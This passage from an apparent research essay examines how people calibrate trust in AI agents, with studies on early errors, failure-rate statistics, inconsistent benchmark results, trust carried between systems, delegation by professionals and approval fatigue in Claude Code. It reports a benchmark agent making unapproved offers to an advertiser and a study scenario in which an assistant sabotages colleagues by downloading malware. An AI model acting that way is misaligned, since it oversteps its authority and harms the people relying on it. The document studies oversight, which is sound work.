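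*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how long a run of wrong answers affects users' trust. In each of 60 rounds, participants judged whether a simulated system had answered a question correctly and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The researchers had invented the questions, so nobody could know the answers, but the system displayed its confidence, which was usually a good guide to whether it was right. For some participants, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and shown with high confidence.

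After the 40th question, people who had seen the system make confident errors still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents in a group that had seen none. Three confident errors had a significant effect, but one did not. Their caution cost them money because the system's confidence had become reliable again and nobody had told them. But sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day. The errors also came after ten normal answers, and no group saw them later, so the experiment does not show that early errors matter more than late ones.

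### Reliance on language models starts high

Unlike the older systems, language models can argue for their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and general facts. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to be persuasive and, in the first four conversations, to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

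The table gives the share of students who accepted the model's answer in that fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from a third experiment with 420 students. In both, the model was always wrong at the end and the student had been right.

| Student's confidence in the fifth answer | Did students learn the right answers along the way? | After four right answers from the model | After four wrong answers |
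|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| High | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance within four conversations. For students who didn't learn them, the model's record had no significant effect, similar to the result for novices who looked at insects. Early errors can make people cautious only if people notice the errors.

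A good record could also mislead students. After four confirmed right answers, two-thirds of them let the model talk them out of a correct answer in which their average confidence had been 95 per cent. Reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only with evidence of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to gain trust as the model proved reliable. Students were still somewhat selective in the first conversation. When the model disagreed with them, 84 per cent accepted its answer if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong.

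People may even react too little to errors they have seen. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents among those who saw one failure, 24 cents among those who saw three and 21 cents among those who saw five.

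If participants had expected the same failure rates to continue and cared only about their average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids would then have been 20 cents lower after five errors than after one, but they were only 6 cents lower. Participants had good reasons to bid cautiously, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have disliked the risk of losing money. Still, the small drop hardly suggests that early errors weigh too heavily.

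Some errors may damage trust more because they look foolish. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people lowered their expectations of an AI more when it failed at something people find easy. This misled them about ChatGPT 3.5, whose results on 414 maths problems had no relation to how hard people found each problem. In a separate experiment, about 900 current or expectant parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some saw answers that were at least close to the subject, while others saw absurd ones, such as baby food recommendations in reply to a question about car seats. After the absurd answers, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent after the more reasonable ones.

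Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between errors on simple and complex diagrams, so the effect may depend on how absurd the error looks. They also varied whether the demonstrations went from easy to hard or hard to easy, but did not report whether the order mattered. Researchers could test whether first outputs have too much influence on reliance by showing everyone the same ten outputs from an agent, with the errors first for some people and last for others, and then measuring how often each group accepts the same new outputs.

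### What five good outputs tell a reviewer

Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong, and its errors occur independently. A reviewer who checks its first five outputs has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no errors.

An agent that has passed five checks could still have a high failure rate. One that fails 45 per cent of its tasks would pass five in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 45 per cent. After *n* checks without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

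| Checks without a failure | Chance that an agent with a 10% failure rate gets this far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% |

The bound is a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess, so five passes are still some evidence that the agent is reliable. If half of all agents failed one task in ten and the other half failed three in ten, five passes would reduce the chance that she has one of the worse agents from 50 to 22 per cent. But if the session ends after one task, she sees only one output.

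Early failures can also mislead a user. If she rejects every agent that fails any of its first five tasks, she will reject about 41 per cent of agents that fail only one task in ten on average.

The figures in the table also hold only if she notices every error. If she catches only 30 per cent of them, an agent that fails one task in ten will seem to fail three in a hundred, and she will find no errors in its first five reviews 86 per cent of the time. Even thirty clean reviews would then be compatible with a true failure rate of about 32 per cent.

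Easy opening tasks make this worse. Starting an unfamiliar agent on routine work limits the harm its mistakes can do, but the results may be a poor guide to how it handles harder work. Suppose an agent fails 2 per cent of routine tasks and 34 per cent of unusual ones, and a quarter of its work is unusual. Its overall failure rate is 10 per cent. If its first five tasks are all routine, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing them all, compared with 59 per cent for five tasks drawn at random from its usual mix. The reviewer may then trust it with unusual work, such as a new type of refund, which it gets wrong about a third of the time.

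Short tasks can mislead in the same way. If an agent makes a mistake that ruins the task at one step in a hundred, it fails about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks but 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice errors build up less regularly, because an agent can repair a mistake or base many later steps on it.

### The same task can end differently

An agent may fail even at a task it has already completed. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, where other language models played the colleagues. Each agent tried every task three times. The best, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, succeeded in 68.2 per cent of its attempts. It solved 84.0 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only 50.0 per cent all three times.

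On about a third of the tasks, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, it would have solved only 32 per cent of them on all three attempts. The actual figure is higher because the agent solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Based on these figures, if the agent solves a task once, it has about a 73 per cent chance of solving it on both of the next two attempts.

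In one task, the agent managed a television station's schedule and had to respond to an advertiser whose programme had lost its slot. It passed every check in one of three attempts. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of these, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it. A reviewer who had seen only the successful attempt would have had no reason to expect the unapproved offers.

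Agents differ in how much their results vary when they repeat a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. On a set of 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18 per cent for the model GPT-Sol to 46 per cent for Sonnet.

Other failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent solved only 11 per cent. Reviewers can learn about such failures more easily, because one bad result is a good predictor of the next.

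Consistency and success therefore need separate measures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of runs scores 0.36. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability also covers how well an agent copes with changed conditions and predicts its own failures.

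### What a useful opening test would contain

The insurance company could test an agent on past changes to its refund code. It already knows which of these changes led to correct payments, so it would not have to rely on a reviewer to spot errors. It would have to hide the later corrections, which the agent could otherwise copy from the project's history.

Another AI model's grading can't easily replace known answers. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade attempts without the benchmark's list of checks, four missed more than half of the failures. To test the checks themselves, the researchers required a correct reference attempt at each task to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong attempts to fail the checks written for them. The company could similarly add errors to a correct refund change and see whether its test catches them.

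The company's test should include hard items of the kind agents fail, which may not be the kind its developers find hard. On the technically easy office tasks in *CoworkerBench*, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks on technical work, but only 69.7 per cent of those that depended on other people, such as whether the agent had the required approval. For refunds, a hard item might be a small change that needs the finance department's consent.

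The test also has to look for the failures that would do the most harm, because a single pass rate counts a badly worded code comment and a double payment equally. Some items should check whether the agent stops when it should, for example when a request leaves out the refund policy. A model's general ability is a poor guide to this kind of restraint. In *CoworkerBench*, more reasoning reduced failures to act by 30 per cent but failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. A broad index of capability correlated strongly with most results (r = 0.87), but only weakly with whether agents kept confidences (r = 0.30).

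The company should run some items more than once, in fresh sessions and with slightly different wording. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers ambiguous instructions, randomness and differences in how an agent plans its work as possible sources of varying results. If the agent succeeds with only one version of a request, writing clearer requests may fix the problem.

Testing an agent on more tasks gives a better estimate of its overall failure rate than repeating the same tasks. Running 20 tasks three times each produces 60 results, but results on the same task tend to be similar. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.78 between repeated scores for its Sonnet agent. At that correlation, the 60 results contain about as much information on the overall failure rate as single runs of 23 different tasks, because 60/(1 + 2 × 0.78) is about 23. Repeated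 runs are useful for checking whether the agent can do a particular task dependably.

A hard test will produce failures, which could put people off an agent that is useful for most of their work. Many of the insect experts who saw errors first never came to trust the system. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing people both correct and incorrect outputs at the start. The company could also report results for routine and unusual changes separately. If the agent passed all 30 routine changes but failed 10 of 30 unusual ones, a reviewer who saw only the average failure rate of 17 per cent would not know when to spend an hour checking.

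She can't test the session that wrote the refund code this way, because it ends when this task does. The company would have to test other sessions of the same model in advance, with the same tools and instructions, and assume this one resembles them.

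## Trust carried from one agent to the next

Nobody can observe a session before it starts, so evidence about a new agent has to come from earlier agents. Relying on that evidence is reasonable to the extent that the new agent shares whatever made the earlier ones succeed or fail. Two products from one vendor, for example, may share a model and a testing process, or they may share only a brand name.

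In experiments, people often carry distrust further than such similarities justify. They also tend to overlook changes that make an old record less relevant.

### Five passes or two hundred tasks

Suppose a new copy of the coding agent has passed all five of its tasks so far. Other copies with the same model, instructions and tools have passed 190 of 200 similar tasks. The estimated failure rate is zero based on the new copy's own results, but one in twenty based on the other copies' results.

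The pooled record is the better guide. Five passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, while by the same calculation 10 failures in 200 tasks are compatible with a rate of at most about 8 per cent. An agent that fails one task in twenty has a 77 per cent chance of passing its first five, so a clean start doesn't show that this copy is better than the rest. If the copies are interchangeable, adding its five results brings the record to 195 passes in 205 tasks and raises the estimated success rate from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent.

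Often something has changed since the record began. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a standard model of people's beliefs that can allow for this. It represents a person's existing belief as a number of imagined past successes and failures, and the larger the number, the less each new result matters. The company could therefore count its 200 old tasks as only 20, or only 2, with the same 95 per cent success rate.

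| Weight of the old record | Estimated success rate if the new copy passes 5 of 5 | If it passes 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks | 95% | 94% |
| 20 tasks | 96% | 84% |
| 2 tasks | 99% | 56% |

The right weight depends on how much similar changes have affected the success rate in the past. A weight of 20 suits a change that typically moves the rate by about five percentage points, and a weight of 2 suits one that moves it by about 13. The company could estimate the typical effect from its own logs if it has changed the agent's instructions several times.

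An agent whose true failure rate is one task in twenty would fail three or more of its first five tasks only about once in 860 times. A reviewer who sees this should suspect that the new copy differs from the old ones in a way nobody has mentioned, and give the old copies' record less weight.

A new model can fail where the old one didn't. New instructions can do as much damage. For example, an agent told to finish without asking questions may guess at a missing refund policy. Access to a new tool, such as the live payment system, allows mistakes that could not have happened in the first 200 tasks.

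The tasks themselves may also be too different. Suppose 180 of the 200 were changes to wording, all successful, and 20 were changes to calculations, half of which failed. The relevant record for the refund code is then 10 successes in 20, and the overall figure of 95 per cent is badly misleading. But the narrower record contains fewer cases, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent.

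*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update reduced its performance. Relying on a good record is most dangerous when the model has changed but its name has not.

### One government algorithm and the next

People can also generalise too readily from failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

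The table shows the results of this experiment and three later ones on similar errors. Scores range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean that participants thought another error was more likely.

| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| The Arkansas story (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| An error in unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate (502 people) | 5.44 | 4.77 |
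| The same, in a new sample (403 people in this row and the next) | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, plus a note that those doing this work differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| An error in disability benefits (304 people, including a third group) | 5.39 | 4.60 |

Participants saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are. In Longoni and colleagues' statistical model, this perception accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference in the second experiment. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, did not reduce the effect, but the note about differences did, leaving no significant gap between algorithms and people.

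All these participants had read about a failure, so the scores don't show how much the story lowered their opinion. Some may already have thought algorithms were unreliable. But a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the note.

Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy algorithms from various contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. The belief that they are all alike may be more accurate for AI agents, because products with different names can run on the same model. A company that says its agent is different from a rival's that failed should be able to explain how.

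The third group in the last experiment read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. The expected likelihood of error fell to 4.30, about the same as for a person alone. These participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, rather than expecting the algorithm to make fewer. The developer reviewing the refund code is in that person's position, and customers reassured by her presence are relying on her to check it.

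It may also matter whether people blame a company or its technology. In a further experiment, 299 participants thought an error more likely from another algorithm (5.14) than from another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). Those who read about a brand mostly assumed that people had made its decisions. When a vendor's agent fails, the vendor's competitors may suffer more if news coverage blames "AI" than if it blames the company.

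Most of these results come from participants' opinions about likely errors. In three of the experiments, participants also said they would be less willing to apply for a public service after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. Participants never had to decide whether to accept a particular output.

### Judging all AIs by one

Moral judgements also carry over from one agent to the next. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 1,400 Americans in two experiments read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

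In the first experiment, the assistant was described as a chatbot or a human, and participants rated assistants of the same kind. In the second, it was called Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
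| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The sabotage damaged the reputation of human assistants about as much as that of chatbots. The effects differed only for the broadest groups, where one AI's misconduct affected opinions of all AIs but one human's did not affect opinions of humanity.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be fair. Most adults have much more experience with people than with AI systems, so one new case can reasonably change their view of AIs more than their view of humans. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

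The label "AI" is a poor basis for judging one agent by another's conduct. If an agent sabotages a company's work because of how its developer trained it, other agents built on the same model deserve much more suspicion than a system from another developer.

### Faulty gauges and oxygen masks

People may distrust one machine because of another even when both are in front of them. Keller and Rice tested this in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment. Participants flew a simulated drone and watched two gauges for errors. An automated aid gave advice about each gauge with 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliability, and participants could follow the advice or ignore it.

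An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it. Half the aids in this set-up could be faulty, so later experiments used four gauges and then eight. Trust in the reliable aids still fell when only one aid in eight was unreliable, and false alarms had a larger effect than missed errors did.

Rice and colleagues then asked 94 people to imagine a flight. About half read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and they trusted the plane's other automated devices less than those who imagined an uneventful flight did. In a second experiment, with 120 people in two groups, a faulty fuel light in an imagined rental car had a similar effect. The only personal characteristic that predicted the loss of trust was how negatively people felt about failures of automation.

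The passengers' reaction is easier to defend than the drone operators'. Passengers knew nothing about how well the landing gear worked, and a fault in the masks is some evidence that the airline is careless with maintenance. The drone operators could compare the good aid's advice with the gauge, so they had better evidence of its reliability than the other aid's mistakes.

If a company's testing agent misses a bug, a reviewer has reason to doubt the company's coding agent when both use the same model or the same team set them up. But if the coding agent has its own record of 200 tasks, that record should count for more. *One Bad Apple* (Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

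### Carry-over with language models

People who see a language model do one job, such as checking grammar, form expectations about how well it will do another, such as planning a trip. Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant that was right on 30 per cent of grammar items, 60 per cent of travel plans and 90 per cent of questions about pictures. Each participant did ten items of each kind, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every item.

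Participants expected the assistant to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of a task for every 10 points higher they had rated it at the end of the previous one. Someone who finished one task with a rating of 80 per cent would therefore start the next expecting about 12 points more accuracy than someone who finished at 40 per cent.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between these tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A participant who has seen an assistant fail at grammar has learned something about how well its makers built it, and can't know in advance that skill at grammar doesn't predict skill at travel planning. Some carry-over may also reflect participants' general optimism, although the statistical model partly allows for this.

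People were slow to correct these expectations. They changed their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. Their beliefs also predicted whether they let the assistant answer for them, so inherited trust affected reliance.

AI agents that work in teams also have to decide how much one teammate's failure should change how they treat the others. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how many fewer costly checks an agent made than the same model without memory. Agents checked a teammate less once it had a good record. After a single failure, some models checked only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious with the whole team. Agents that checked everything also failed, more often through indecision than through misplaced trust.

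Checking the whole team after one agent fails makes sense if the teammates run on the same model and the failure could recur in any of them. Otherwise it is mostly wasted effort. To decide whether to check, an agent or a human reviewer would need to know what the teammates have in common.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

A bad record does its owner little harm if they can start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show why this makes it rational to distrust newcomers, even though most have done nothing wrong. They were writing about people on the internet, such as a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

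In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and can cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what a name has done before. With permanent names, players can punish cheats in the next round, and almost everyone cooperates. But if new names are free and players treat newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again.

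Established players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means sometimes cheating a newcomer who cooperates. Suppose new players replace a tenth of the group each round. Cheating gains a player 1 point immediately, but a cheater who starts again as a newcomer may lose a point to an established player instead of gaining one, and can't collect dues that round. To remove the gain from cheating and starting again, established players have to cheat about 58 per cent of the newcomers they meet. The average payoff then falls from 1 to about 0.95 points per round, because they cheat honest newcomers too.

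Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers. Players could trust all newcomers and stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A coding session has no future payoff to protect, so the argument applies to whoever names and deploys the agent. A vendor in an online marketplace could withdraw an agent after bad reviews and list the same software under another name. This would be worth doing if customers trusted new listings as much as established ones. Customers who give a new agent only small jobs, or pay only after checking the work, make the vendor earn trust under each new name.

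The model is about motives, but agents in a market also differ greatly in skill. Suppose 80 of 100 new listings are new products that fail 5 per cent of their tasks, and 20 are renamed old ones that fail 40 per cent. A customer who can't tell them apart faces an average failure rate of 12 per cent.

Distrust of newcomers makes less sense inside the insurance company, because the company can see from its logs which model, instructions and tools a session uses. When a new session has a known configuration, distrusting it as a newcomer would mean ignoring that configuration's record of 190 passes in 200.

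### What a lasting identifier should identify

Friedman and Resnick consider charging for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep poorer people out. In a market for agents, such a fee would favour large vendors. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one for a given setting, and cryptography keeps even the intermediary from knowing which identifier belongs to whom. People can still use other names, but doing so gives others reason to distrust them.

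This works for people because there is only one of each. But an agent's owner can run a thousand copies under one identifier, or replace the model behind that identifier and keep its good record. Friedman and Resnick describe a related problem at the auction site eBay, where feedback followed members who changed their names but not those who registered again with a new e-mail address.

An identifier for agents would therefore have to include more than a name. The limit of one identifier per setting makes most sense for the person or company responsible for the agent, since they are harder to replace than software. The identifier should also record the agent's exact configuration, so that a change of model starts a new record while the old one stays visible. It should record the individual session too, so that someone can trace a particular mistake.

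Proposals for AI systems cover parts of this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, with information attached about the system behind them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in 2025, has agents publish a card with details such as their name, provider, version and skills. The card helps other software find and use an agent, but it is the provider's own description rather than a record of the agent's results.

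A shared record would also depend on customers reporting failures. eBay's founder once had to urge users to leave negative feedback after bad trades, apparently because they feared getting it in return. An insurance company might be just as reluctant to let its competitors know that an agent had mistakenly paid ten thousand refunds.

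## Professionals who hand an agent a whole task

Even when an agent has a good record, someone has to judge each piece of work it delivers. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do this with a current agent. Those who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but their work was no better.

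The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each, at one large technology company. They had 30 minutes for a test the company had used to hire data scientists, and they thought aloud while they worked. They all used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. They were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for that information. They might assume that people who often work late are more likely to leave.

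Without guidance, the agent calculates the stand-in from columns such as late working hours, then uses the same columns to predict it. The prototype appears to be about 90 per cent accurate or better, but it has only learned the rule the agent made up to calculate the stand-in. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it.

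### More finished, less understood

Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants four questions: how far they trusted AI with data analysis and with unsupervised work, and how comfortable they were delegating ordinary and high-stakes tasks to it. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers measure the trust participants had before the session's agent did anything.

The study measured expertise with 28 self-ratings, four for each of seven data-science skills, and classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices. One of the four ratings was how often people used AI for the skill, so the scale partly measures familiarity with AI. Expertise and trust were also correlated (r = 0.51), and only one expert had low trust, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

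Two researchers then rated how involved each participant had been, from 1 (the agent worked alone) to 5 (the person was fully involved). More involved participants finished less of the task (ρ = −0.59) but could explain their work better afterwards (ρ = 0.73). The table groups the results by how participants began.

| How participants began | People (experts) | Required work completed | Validity score |
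|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 (3) | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 (1) | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke the task into parts | 5 (4) | 18% | 65% |

Two designers completed everything the test required but answered none of the questions about their own work correctly. One of them had sent the agent only two messages. A data scientist answered every question correctly but completed only an eighth of the work. The time limit probably sharpened this trade-off, since job applicants had been given several days.

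According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weak. Participants who understood their work well had an average validity score of 62 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the rest, and the difference could be due to chance. The scoring also favoured people who had built less, because graders left out any item that didn't apply. For example, someone who never trained a model couldn't lose points for label leakage.

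Trust had no significant link with how complete or valid the work was, but people with more trust were more confident in its quality (ρ = 0.68) and felt more successful (ρ = 0.45). Some of this confidence may have come from expertise. Even so, a manager who asks an employee whether they are sure of their work may learn more about the employee's attitude to AI than about the work.

Low trust didn't protect people either. The designer with the least trust in AI still gave the agent most of the work because she didn't know how to do it herself. She told the researchers she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Her validity score was 38 per cent.

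### What the experts did differently

Four of the eight experts chose the method themselves and challenged what the agent produced. One wanted to plot the data to check the agent's summary. Another started with the simplest possible signal so he could follow what was happening. No novice reviewed the agent's work this critically. Novices more often let the agent choose the method and then approved the result.

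Experts scored an average of 51 per cent on the questions about their work, and novices 22 per cent. But three experts scored zero. One of them had handed the task to three sub-agents without looking at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result. Label leakage affected four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices. Only two participants showed any awareness of it, both experienced data scientists who had stayed closely involved.

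Some novices asked the agent to check itself. One had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both handed in work that was complete but had label leakage. A list of requirements is a poor test for leakage, because a prototype can contain every required part and still predict nothing.

Participants also reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without AI, and the researchers had planted errors in both. Most people noticed errors that they could see in the text. For example, 70 per cent objected that the analysis left out employees who didn't use a certain tool. The text also explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the reported correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. Nobody noticed this error, which required comparing a claim with a number. The developer reviewing the refund code has to make the same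 kind of comparison when she checks the agent's description against nine files and the company's refund policy.

People may not realise how little they check. Before the session, participants used the same five-point scale to rate how much human involvement agents need in their usual work. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than their answer implied, and none was more. The unfamiliar task may explain part of this gap, since people can't easily guide work they don't understand.

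The gap is a reason to be cautious about studies of intentions. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), for instance, asked engineering students what they would do if an AI could summarise another, similar video for them. They could reject its help, use the summary after checking it, or delegate the job fully. People who say they would check the summary may check less than they expect to.

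### Plans that look right

Many agents present a plan before they start, which should give people a chance to catch mistakes early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who gave an agent six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or only watch.

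Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. The flawed plan for exchanging currency, for example, put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out.

The table covers the 63 people who could only watch. It compares the share who trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome with the share of cases in which it did.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
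|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 per cent of people trusted a flawed plan and 87 per cent trusted a good one. All the plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, which may be why people found them convincing.

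He and colleagues' measure of calibrated trust needs careful interpretation because it is based on the quality of the plan, not the outcome. They counted people as wrong to trust the credit card plan, although the agent usually paid the bill correctly, and as right to trust the plan for Japan, although the agent nearly always went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary. People trusted almost everything, regardless of the quality of the plan or the outcome.

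Watching the agent exchange the currency helped somewhat. Beforehand, 89 per cent had trusted the plan; afterwards, 52 per cent still trusted the outcome.

Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement, and it often made good plans worse. When participants could edit the plan but not correct the agent's actions, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent on the alarm task and rose only from 0 to 10 per cent on the currency exchange task. Correcting individual actions was more useful on the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6 to 23 per cent, though most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

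The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than those in use now, so its failure rates are out of date. People may still have trouble telling good plans from bad ones, because better models make fewer mistakes but also write more convincingly.

### What approval rates leave out

Companies that sell agents can observe far more people than any experiment could include. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

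Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that people switch from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the difference could be partly mechanical, because users who have turned off approvals have to interrupt the agent to stop a mistake, whereas those who approve each action can refuse permission.

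Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In 32 per cent of cases, they were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help. The comparison between new and experienced users also leaves out people who gave up on the product early, perhaps after a bad experience.

A more basic problem with approval rates is that the logs don't record which actions people should have approved. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the requests are harmful. One user rejects exactly those 30, while another rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97 per cent, but the first user's reliance is perfectly calibrated and the second's overreliance rate is 100 per cent.

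Users approve 97 per cent of these requests in practice, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To find out what people miss, the company had a research vendor replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

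The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files could disappear. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests for approval with an automated check, which has been the default on several of its plans since August 2026. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The comparison doesn't cover harmless commands, so it can't show how much useful work each method would have stopped.

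The change will make future logs even harder to interpret. Users once had to choose to run a session without manual approval, but now they may just have kept the default setting.

People do look more closely at some requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, far more than He and colleagues' results would suggest. These users know their own projects and can easily ask for a different plan. One plan also covers many actions, so reading it carefully is a better use of time than reading yet another request to run a command. But a rejected plan may have been good, and the logs don't record that either.

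### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. The mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, gives a condition for when a worker who has delegated a task does best not to check the result:

(1 − *p*) × (*V* × *w* − *C*) × *d* ≤ *k*

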